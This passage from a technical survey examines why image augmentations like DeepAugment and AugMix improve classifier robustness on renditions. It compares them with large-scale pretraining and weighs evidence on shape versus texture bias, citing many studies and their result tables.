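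Either way, augmentation can help with a natural shift by the measure that Taori and colleagues designed, effective robustness. Their own result still holds for other shifts, because the same DeepAugment networks have no effective robustness on the photographs by Recht and colleagues or on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in varied scenes. Across all the networks with special training or extra data, robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions are only weakly correlated (r = 0.35). Among networks that use robustness methods other than adversarial training, however, the correlation is 0.76, so an augmentation method's score on corruptions does help predict its score on renditions.

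Judged by the gap alone, the adversarially trained network would be the most robust ResNet-50 in the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues:

| ResNet-50 training | Ordinary accuracy | Rendition accuracy | Gap in points | τ in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 | – |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 | +10.7 |
| Adversarial | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 | −4.7 |

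The gap shrank because accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 17.2 points and accuracy on renditions by only 4.7. Effective robustness also makes the network look better than it is. The straight line from the previous example would predict a rendition accuracy below zero, but the same line drawn on the logit scale predicts about 8%. That gives the network an effective robustness of roughly 23 points, although this extrapolates the line very far. An engineer who went by the gap or by ρ alone would choose a network that is worse on both kinds of picture. Only τ shows the problem.

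Other forms of adversarial training do better. A network that combines adversarial training with layers designed to remove noise from the activations had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7, according to Taori and colleagues. AdvProp, which also trains on adversarial pictures, reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, the highest in their tests for a network without extra data. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the view that training data matters more than augmentation. Taori and colleagues leave open why adversarial training helps with renditions.

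### Pretraining on more pictures

The largest gains on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, nevertheless came from data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 that was pretrained to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram pictures and then trained on ImageNet. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% without the Instagram pictures and 47.9% with DeepAugment and AugMix instead. Pretraining therefore removed 33.3 percentage points of error, and augmentation removed 9.6. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, networks trained on extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R.

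The number of pictures can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled pictures, lowered ResNet-50's error on renditions only from 63.9% to 62.8%. It helped more with corruptions, lowering the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 65.8, about as much as AugMix did. Taori and colleagues also tested networks trained on YFCC, a collection of 100 million pictures, and several of these had an effective robustness near or below zero on ImageNet-R.

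Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of quantity by shrinking ImageNet. They trained networks on fractions of the pictures, from a half down to 1/32, and separately on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy fell on both the original photographs and the new ones collected by Recht and colleagues, but effective robustness did not change. Adding more pictures of the same kind therefore raises accuracy on both sets without lifting a network above the line. The experiment only covers sets smaller than ImageNet, so much larger sets might behave differently.

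The Instagram result is more likely due to the large amount of art people post there. ImageNet excluded renditions, but Hendrycks and colleagues see no reason to think that the Instagram collection did. They conclude that nobody can tell whether ImageNet-R is a distribution shift for the network trained on it without looking at the training pictures. Taori and colleagues asked the collection's developers about its contents but did not have enough information to estimate the share of renditions.

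### Training CLIP without renditions

Four years later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues answered the question for a different model, CLIP. CLIP is trained on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar activations. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a lighthouse", and picks the closest. This requires no labelled training pictures. CLIP's early success on renditions led many researchers to believe it could generalise to unfamiliar styles.

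Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted to train CLIP on web pictures without any renditions. They first labelled 19,000 random pictures from the web collection by hand, mainly by texture. They labelled a picture natural if its texture was fine and realistic, a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, and ambiguous if it had a mixture of the two. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

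They then trained several programs to sort pictures by these labels and kept two, one for finding natural pictures and one for finding renditions. They set both strictly enough that 98% of the pictures each one picked out of a validation set were correct. At that setting, the first program finds only 41% of the natural pictures and the second only 35% of the renditions. Of 200 million web pictures, about 57 million went into a set called LAION-Natural, 16 million into LAION-Rendition, and the rest into neither.

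The main experiment trains the same small version of CLIP from scratch on different sets of about 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of natural photographs and seven of renditions, after the same programs had removed pictures of the wrong kind from the tests:

| Training pictures | Natural photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
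| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP is trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while its accuracy on photographs doesn't fall. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million pictures. On most of the rendition tests, the model trained only on photographs had about 40% of the accuracy of one trained on random web pictures, whatever the size of the set. These results give no sign that adding more photographs would close the gap.

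In an earlier study, the group removed close matches to the test pictures from the web collection and found that CLIP still did well. This test wasn't sufficient, because the new programs show that at least 6.4% of the filtered collection, or more than 11 million pictures, were still renditions. Removing the near-copies of one lighthouse cartoon leaves thousands of other cartoons from which a network can learn what cartoons look like.

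Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not check that the natural and rendition sets contain the same objects in the same proportions. This probably matters little, because the natural-only model does so well on photographs of the test objects. They also did not study the ambiguous pictures, which may be important. They estimate that renditions make up 8 to 14% of the random web pictures and 23% of the mixture with 13 million renditions, but models trained on the two sets have nearly the same accuracy on renditions. Either a small share of renditions is enough or the ambiguous pictures also help.

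For a classifier that has never trained on renditions, distorting the existing photographs still seems to help more than collecting new ones of the same kind. CLIP trained on natural pictures had about 44 times as many training pictures as ordinary ImageNet networks, but its effective robustness on renditions was close to theirs. DeepAugment and AugMix put ResNet-50 about 10 points above those networks without any new photographs. The comparison is rough because the models differ in many ways.

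The few renditions in ImageNet probably don't explain this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on about a million ImageNet pictures that their program had marked as natural, and compared it with networks trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet. They found no significant difference on any test set, including the renditions.

### Natural pictures inside ImageNet-R

The test set has the opposite problem, because not all of its pictures are renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their programs on all 30,000 as well as labelling a sample by hand, and the result depended on how strict the programs were:

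| Method | Renditions | Natural | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 1,000 pictures | 85.9% | 2.2% | 11.9% |
| Programs at normal settings | 64.4% | 9.8% | 25.8% |
| Programs at strict settings | 52.8% | 3.6% | 43.6% |

The hand labels are probably closest to the truth, because the programs label a picture ambiguous whenever they disagree. The cleaned version of ImageNet-R keeps only the pictures that the strict programs classify as renditions. These 15,847 pictures still cover all 200 classes.

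The natural pictures have little effect on the comparison between augmentation methods. Suppose 2.2% of ImageNet-R is natural and ResNet-50 gets 92.1% of those pictures right, as it does on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy r on the rest then follows from

0.022 × 92.1 + 0.978 × r = 36.1

which gives 34.8%. The same calculation for DeepAugment with AugMix gives 45.8% instead of 46.8%. Both scores fall by about a point, and the gain from augmentation hardly changes, from 10.7 points to about 10.9.

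The ambiguous pictures could have a larger effect. Cleaning the seven rendition tests lowered the natural-only CLIP's average from 22.0% to 17.8%, but barely changed the scores of the two models trained on the mixtures with renditions. Published scores on renditions are therefore probably a few points too high for models trained only on photographs. Some of the drop in CLIP's average may instead come from the cleaning itself, since strict filtering programs tend to keep the pictures that look least like photographs.

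### Whether training on renditions counts as robustness

A company that wants to recognise objects in paintings has no reason to mind if its classifier learned from paintings, so for that purpose the Instagram pictures are a better solution than DeepAugment. But when engineers don't know what kind of pictures a network will face, a high score on ImageNet-R after training on millions of drawings and photos of toys is very little evidence that the network would cope with a kind it hasn't seen.

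The more interesting version of the data view is that varied real pictures also help with styles that are missing from the training set. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this directly. They used DomainNet, a collection of the same objects in six styles, and trained CLIP models on different mixtures of these styles while keeping the total number of pictures similar. The test was always to recognise sketches of certain objects:

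| Training pictures | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural pictures | 19.5% |
| Natural pictures and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other DomainNet objects | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and rough doodles to the training data improved accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although none of these pictures came from the sketch collection. That is about 43% of the improvement from including sketches of the tested objects. This is probably the best evidence that training data matters more than augmentation, because the improvement doesn't depend on familiarity with the test style. It also fits the variety argument for DeepAugment, except that here the variety comes from real pictures.

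Adding sketches of only some of the DomainNet objects to the training set slightly lowered accuracy on the other objects, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, classifying every sketch as one of the objects sketched in the training set. To check this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

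CLIP failed on the rough doodles even after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed doodles quite differently from other pictures, with few shared features in its inner layers. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also became more robust as the number of styles rose, though they always did worse than CLIP.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested mixtures of renditions and photographs in larger training sets. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what models learn from photographs carries over to renditions. Per image, however, renditions were much more effective. For a fixed total number of images, the paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to photographs as between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1, so the two agree only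 on an even mixture.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) addresses the same problem differently, starting with a CLIP model already trained on web data. It uses unlearning to make the model forget certain styles, which can then serve as unseen ones. This avoids training a large model from scratch for every style that researchers want to hold out.

### Scores of web-trained models in 2025 and 2026

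Models trained on billions of captioned pictures have almost solved ImageNet-R. *Perception Encoder* (2025) compares several such models, which all classify pictures by matching them to text, without further training on ImageNet:

| Model | Weights in the image network | Training pairs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 96.6% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 5.4 billion | 96.5% |
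| Perception Encoder, smallest | 0.09 billion | 5.4 billion | 88.7% |

Size alone doesn't explain these scores. The smallest Perception Encoder has about as many weights in its image network as ResNeXt-101, which gets 52.1% of the renditions right with DeepAugment and AugMix. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the smallest Perception Encoder also trained briefly to imitate the largest one.

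The web-trained models also do better on a shift where DeepAugment gave no benefit. The largest Perception Encoder gets 85.4% on the original ImageNet photographs and 80.2% on the new ones collected by Recht and colleagues, a drop of 5.2 points, compared with about 12 for the ResNet-50s trained with augmentation. Part of the difference may be because the Perception Encoder didn't train on ImageNet's own training set, so it has less of an advantage on the original test.

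Label errors also make small differences between web-trained and ImageNet-trained models hard to interpret. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ordinary validation photographs of 625 ImageNet classes and allowed several correct labels per picture. The measured accuracy of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that can also answer questions about pictures, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. The largest SigLIP 2 gained 3.0 points, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, lost 0.1. Errors in the original labels therefore make web-trained models look worse on ordinary photographs, which lowers the baseline in the formula for effective robustness and makes these models look more robust than they are. Correcting the labels might erase a lead of two points, though not a lead of 29.

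LAION-C, the test by Li and colleagues, is a better guide to how these models handle something new, since its six distortions are rare even on the web. It asks for one of 16 broad classes, so guessing would give about 6%:

| Classifier | Accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5% |
| Best human participant | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human participant | 47.0% |
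| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9% |

The large lead over ResNet-50 suggests that broad training helps even with unfamiliar distortions, although the best models are also far larger and have a different design. On some distortions, they may succeed partly by using the background. When small stickers cover almost the whole object, some models still give the right answer, and Li and colleagues think these models use the few background details that remain visible.

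Training on the distortions themselves still makes a great difference. Li and colleagues took a large web-trained transformer and trained it further on ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted pictures rose from about 57% to 88%, with almost no loss on clean ones. The distorted pictures had contained enough information, but the model had not learned to use it from billions of web pictures.

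Pretraining on more web data does not always give higher accuracy on LAION-C. Two medium-sized transformers score almost the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 85.4% and 85.5%. The first, pretrained on web images with CLIP's method, scores 36.4% on LAION-C. The second, pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K with a recipe that relies heavily on augmentation, scores 47.1%. The first also cuts images into coarser patches, which may account for part of the difference.

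## Whether the gains come from relying less on texture

The usual explanation for why distorted copies help with renditions is that they scramble texture, so the classifier learns to rely more on shape. This claim is narrower and easier to check than the variety view, which only requires that fragile cues of some kind become less useful. If it is right, networks trained on distorted copies should rely more on shape and be better at recognising objects with unfamiliar textures, and networks that rely more on shape should do better on renditions.

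### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first tested for a texture bias by removing texture from images. ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks recognised objects well in colour and greyscale images, but they did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on drawings of an object's edges. This result is ambiguous, since a network may fail on silhouettes simply because they look nothing like photographs.

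They therefore made pictures that look more natural but contain contradictory evidence, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 broad classes, and used only originals that all four networks classified correctly. Style transfer then combined a shape from one set with a texture from the other to make 1,280 pictures. People and networks had to choose one of the 16 classes for each. The score is

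shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet.

Training a ResNet-50 only on Stylized-ImageNet greatly raised its shape bias, to 81%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. To check that stylising removes local texture, Geirhos and colleagues used a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches of 9×9 pixels. Its top five answers included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of stylised pictures when it was trained and tested on those. Tiny patches are enough to identify many ImageNet photographs, so training on them does little to make a network learn much else.

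Training on ordinary and stylised pictures together brought strong gains on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to greater use of shape, since noise, rain and snow disturb local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. However, the stylised pictures changed both the shape bias and the robustness, so the experiment can't show that one caused the other. One result also fits the explanation poorly. The network trained only on stylised pictures did worse on blurred pictures than the ordinary one, although moderate blur removes texture and leaves the overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network relied on the sharp edges in the stylised pictures.

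### What changes a network's shape bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a convolutional network's design affects its texture bias less than augmentation does. They trained networks on large letters made up of many copies of a different small letter, and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. So nothing in its design prevents it from learning shape, even though it builds everything up from small patches. When they trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet with the same standard cropping, shape bias ranged from 11.2% to 28.2%. Changing the augmentation raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%.

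Part of the bias toward texture comes from random cropping, a standard augmentation. During training, engineers usually crop a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. This often cuts off the object's outline but keeps plenty of texture. When ResNet-50 was trained on central crops instead, its shape bias was 28.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 5.9 percentage points lower.

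Hermann and colleagues then added simple distortions one after another. They also tested the networks on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of about 50,000 drawings of objects from all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
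| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape bias and accuracy on sketches both rise, as the texture explanation predicts, but mostly at different steps. Colour distortion alone brings 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, while raising shape bias by 6.3 points. The remaining steps more than double the shape bias but add only 2.4 points on sketches. Perhaps colour distortion helps mainly because its effect resembles the lack of colour in sketches, rather than because it makes the network rely more on shape.

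The score also does not show how often a network recognises either cue. Standard ResNet-50 gave the shape's label for 11.7% of the conflicting pictures and the texture's label for 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. After the last step, the figures were 38.3% and 23.3%. This network did become better at recognising shapes, but a score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

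### Shape bias and accuracy on renditions

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested the link between shape bias and robustness on 48 ResNet-50 models that differ only in how they were trained. They ran every test themselves with the same settings, whereas earlier comparisons had often mixed architectures or copied scores from papers that prepared the test images differently.

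The table gives their results for the main augmentation methods and for four networks that do not fit the pattern. The stylised test has only 16 broad classes, so its scores are much higher than they would be with 1,000.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Photographs | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches | Stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 36.2% | 24.1% | 37.1% |
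| AugMix | 30% | 77.5% | 41.0% | 28.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepAugment | 39% | 76.7% | 42.3% | 29.5% | 49.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 46.8% | 32.6% | 57.5% |
| NoisyMix, another augmentation method | 32% | 77.1% | 45.8% | 31.2% | 49.4% |
| Noise training | 51% | 67.2% | 36.6% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| Stylised pictures only | 81% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% | 90.9% |
| Modern training recipe (B1K) | 19% | 79.2% | 43.0% | 31.2% | 42.9% |

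The first four rows match what the texture explanation predicts. DeepAugment nearly doubles the shape bias, adding AugMix raises it further, and accuracy on all three kinds of altered picture rises in the same order. The other four rows fit the explanation much less well. Noise training gives almost the same shape bias as DeepAugment and AugMix together, but its accuracy on renditions is 10 points lower. The modern recipe beats DeepAugment on renditions even though its shape bias is slightly lower than that of ordinary training.

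Across the ordinary network and the 12 networks trained with some form of augmentation, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy on renditions is 0.66. Without the noise-trained network it is 0.96, so shape bias predicts the order of most of these methods on renditions very well. The noise-trained network is an exception partly because its accuracy is poor in general, 9 points below ordinary training even on photographs. Similarly, the modern recipe's high accuracy on photographs probably explains some of its success on renditions.

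The link weakens further with other kinds of training. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy on renditions peaks at 41.0% with a shape bias of 45%, then falls to 34.8% as shape bias reaches 72%. Among the remaining networks, Gavrikov and Keuper find only a moderate correlation between shape bias and average accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylised pictures. They also find that networks with more shape bias tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. They conclude that shape bias may help networks recognise objects in new styles but can't explain robustness in general.

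Even where the correlation is strong, augmentation could raise both numbers without one causing the other. Another measurement by Gavrikov and Keuper suggests that the networks do more than rely less on texture. They filtered photographs to leave only coarse patterns or only fine detail, and divided each network's accuracy on these pictures by its accuracy on intact ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 63% of its accuracy on coarse patterns and 1% on fine detail. With DeepAugment and AugMix, it kept 84% and 9%. If the augmentation worked by making the network ignore fine texture, its ability to use fine detail should have fallen, but it rose. The network still uses some fine detail, though this may be thin outlines rather than texture.

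### More shape bias without more robustness

Gavrikov and Keuper cite a direct counterexample to the idea that shape bias makes networks robust to corruptions. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to teach shape without the variety that stylising adds. They reduced each training photograph to an edge map, a black-and-white drawing of its main contours. An edge map keeps the shapes in a photograph but almost none of the texture, and each photograph yields only one edge map.

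They trained a small ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, first on the altered pictures alone and then on these together with ordinary photographs. All versions had an accuracy of about 87% on ordinary photographs. The next table gives their answers on 100 cue-conflict pictures and their average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions:

| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
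|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made the network choose the shape four times as often as ordinary training, but its accuracy on corrupted pictures fell slightly. Adding painted styles to the edge maps raised accuracy by almost 10 points. The best result came from blending these stylised edge maps half and half with the original photographs, which brought texture back and cut the number of shape answers by more than half. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylising works because it varies the appearance of pictures while keeping them close to natural ones, and that the greater use of shape is a by-product.

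The comparison with ordinary training is convincing, but the comparison between edge maps and stylised photographs depends on how shape bias is measured. Mummadi and colleagues count shape answers, and the edge-map network has more of them, 46 to 34. The formula of Geirhos and colleagues gives the edge-map network a shape bias of 46/61, or 75%, and the stylised one 34/36, or 94%, so on that measure the more robust network is also the more shape-biased. But the blended pictures gave a shape bias of only 63% and the highest accuracy of all, so the counterexample holds on either measure.

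Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-50, where accuracy on corrupted pictures was 58.0% after ordinary training, 52.2% with edge maps and 78.2% with stylised photographs. They did not test renditions, for which outlines may matter more than they do for noise. The shape explanation could still hold if edge maps teach the wrong kind of shape. Thin black-and-white lines are easy to lose in noise or blur, so a network that has learned to look for them may be fragile.

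In another experiment, they froze the convolutional filters of an ordinary trained network and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift the activations after each layer. Retraining these numbers on pictures with Gaussian blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining them on stylised pictures doubled the number of shape answers. The ordinary network had therefore already learned features that survive blur and features that respond to shape, but gave them little weight. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that a network's later layers contain more information about shape than the network uses in its answers. Distorted copies may help largely by changing how much weight a network gives to features it would learn anyway.

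### Removing one cue at a time

All these results use the cue-conflict test in some form, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test itself is misleading. They make three criticisms of its design:

- The transferred textures are not pure. They keep colours and pieces of local shape, such as parts of a chair, so an answer that counts as "texture" may rest on something else.
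- The texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from every position will have more evidence for the texture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that show the outline of each class, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

Burgert and colleagues also distinguish between preferring a cue and relying on it. A network may label a picture "elephant" because elephant skin fills it, yet still recognise an ordinary elephant when the skin texture is removed. To measure reliance, they remove one cue at a time from normal photographs and measure the remaining accuracy.

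They used 50 photographs in each of 16 classes and showed them to 20 people for a fifth of a second each. To remove overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as a wheel or an ear. For texture they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and for colour they converted the picture to grey. The figures are shares of each observer's accuracy on the intact photographs:

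| Observer | Without overall shape | Without local shape | With texture smoothed | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when a filter smooths away texture, but only 28% when shuffling pieces of the image destroys local shape. A network that relied mostly on texture should have stayed accurate on the shuffled images, since each piece keeps its surface pattern. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend on local shape, and that better training can make them rely on it less.

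However, the bilateral filter removes texture less thoroughly than shuffling removes shape. Burgert and colleagues tested both on 800 photographs, with nearly the same settings as in the main experiment. The filter left about 52% of the original texture, while 6×6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 therefore reached its 80% accuracy with around half the texture still present, and its accuracy might drop much further without the rest. Shuffling also adds false edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

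Part of the disagreement also comes from different definitions of texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a mass of bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use texture to mean fine repeated detail, and they count a recognisable part of an object as local shape. A network that identifies cars by their wheels, wherever the wheels are, could therefore count as texture-biased under the first definition and shape-reliant under the second. Both groups' results are compatible with a network that makes little use of an object's overall outline.

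Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, support much of the criticism and agree that many cue-conflict pictures are hard to interpret. In a study, 88 participants agreed well about the shapes in those pictures but poorly about the textures (0.73 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kim, Lee and colleagues also point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. But they think the alternative from Burgert and colleagues doesn't fully account for low-level texture either.

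Kim and colleagues built a test of 6,000 pictures that each show only a shape or only a texture. Half of its 20 classes are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as strawberries. The test measures how high the correct label ranks among all of a network's answers. Standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, which is almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. Five networks trained with texture-distorting augmentation moved significantly towards shape on both tests, so this effect of augmentation does not seem to be an artefact of the cue-conflict test. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it showed the shifts they expected. They also found that more accurate versions of ResNet-50 tend to be better at using both shape and texture,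 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks should be trained not to use texture.

Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about a training method. The modern recipe that Burgert and colleagues used more than doubles the accuracy ResNet-50 keeps without local shape, and brings it closer to people on every cue. But Gavrikov and Keuper's networks from the same family of recipes have a shape bias of around 20% or lower, which is no closer to people than that of ordinarily trained networks. Nobody in this debate has run the cue-removal test on DeepAugment. If DeepAugment mainly teaches shape, its networks should lose less accuracy than ordinary ones when the filter smooths texture and more when shuffling breaks up shape. If it teaches them to use more kinds of evidence, they should lose less in both cases.

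### New textures and materials

Another way to test the explanation is to give familiar objects textures they don't normally have. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates realistic pictures from short descriptions. The descriptions paired objects from 113 ImageNet classes with an unusual texture ("a knitted backpack"), material ("a backpack made of leather") or background ("a backpack in the wheat field").

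Most of these pictures were easy for a large CLIP model, which recognised 94% of the objects with changed textures or materials and 96% of those with changed backgrounds. To make a difficult test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. They then paid online workers to confirm that people could still recognise the object or see that it would serve the same purpose. This left 4,835 pictures.

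They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four that had trained with augmentation:

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-D | mCE on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 81.7 | 65.8% |
| Adversarial noise training | 10.1% | 76.7 | 66.0% |
| DeepAugment | 9.4% | 70.3 | 66.5% |
| Style transfer | 8.8% | 78.5 | 63.4% |
| AugMix | 8.8% | 74.7 | 66.9% |

(All five networks score worse on ImageNet-C and on ordinary photographs than in other papers, so the figures are best compared only with each other.)

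Every augmentation lowers the corruption error, but none improves accuracy on ImageNet-D. DeepAugment lowers accuracy by only 0.85 points, or about 41 pictures, which is weak evidence that it does harm. Higher accuracy is possible on this test, since the larger ResNet-152 gets 14.4% without special augmentation. Zhang and colleagues also removed pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets right, which should have favoured the augmented networks, if anything.

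Still, this is weaker evidence about texture than it first appears, because 3,764 of the pictures have a changed background, and only 498 have a changed texture and 573 a changed material. Zhang and colleagues give only overall scores for the augmentation methods. Suppose DeepAugment raised accuracy by 5 points on the textures and materials and lowered it by 2.5 points on the backgrounds. The overall change would be

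0.22 × 5 − 0.78 × 2.5 ≈ −0.85 points

which is what they measured. A real gain on new textures could therefore be hidden in the total, though there is no particular reason to think that DeepAugment makes backgrounds harder. Separate scores for the three groups would settle this.

Adding relevant training pictures helped far more than any of these augmentations. Zhang and colleagues continued training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus about 111,000 of the generated pictures that their four networks had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%, compared with 10.4% when they added the same number of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The same program generated the test pictures, so resemblance to them probably accounts for much of this gain. But the generated pictures also helped slightly more than extra ImageNet pictures on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs (26.1% against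 24.8%).

### Missing textures and misleading ones

If DeepAugment's lack of benefit on ImageNet-D extends to the pictures with new textures, it most likely helps on renditions but not on these pictures because a rendition usually removes texture, while a new material replaces it with a texture typical of something else. An ink drawing of a lighthouse has no brickwork, and its pen strokes are not typical of any other ImageNet class, so the classifier only has to recognize the lighthouse without one of its usual cues. A lighthouse knitted from wool has a realistic texture that belongs to other classes, such as cardigans, so the classifier has to recognize the lighthouse despite a misleading cue.

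Training on DeepAugment's distorted copies can teach a network to tolerate unfamiliar texture, because the smears and false edges in them are mostly meaningless. The copies are less useful for teaching it to ignore familiar texture that is misleading. A third of the training pictures are clean photographs, where familiar texture still helps identify the class, as wool does for woollen things. The stylised test fits this account, since DeepAugment raises accuracy by 12 points on pictures whose painted textures are new to the network and aren't evidence for any particular class. When texture and shape indicate different classes, as in the cue-conflict pictures, almost half of the correct answers match the texture even for the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

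Mummadi and colleagues made training images that could test this by taking styles from other ImageNet photographs instead of paintings, so that one object might have the fur or feathers of another. On corrupted images, training with these styles worked nearly as well as training with painted ones. If misleading texture is the real difficulty, it should help more than DeepAugment or painted styles on the texture and material parts of ImageNet-D, even if it doesn't help more on renditions.

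## Why results differ between datasets

DeepAugment's best results come from ImageNet photographs and from tests built around the same classes. On some other datasets it makes a classifier much worse. Among the five augmentations that Yoo and Yoon compared on several datasets, DeepAugment brought the largest gain on corrupted ImageNet photographs and the largest falls on two collections that mix photographs with art. They think the outcome depends on whether an augmentation produces some copies that are almost identical to the original picture. Their results support this only partly, and another group got a very different result for DeepAugment on CIFAR-10.

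### Five augmentations on six tests

Yoo and Yoon tested RandAugment, PixMix and StyleAug as well as DeepAugment and AugMix. RandAugment applies a few random operations such as rotation, PixMix blends other pictures into the photograph, and StyleAug gives each picture a random style. They trained small convolutional networks for the corruption tests, one of which uses tinyImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel pictures in 200 ImageNet classes.

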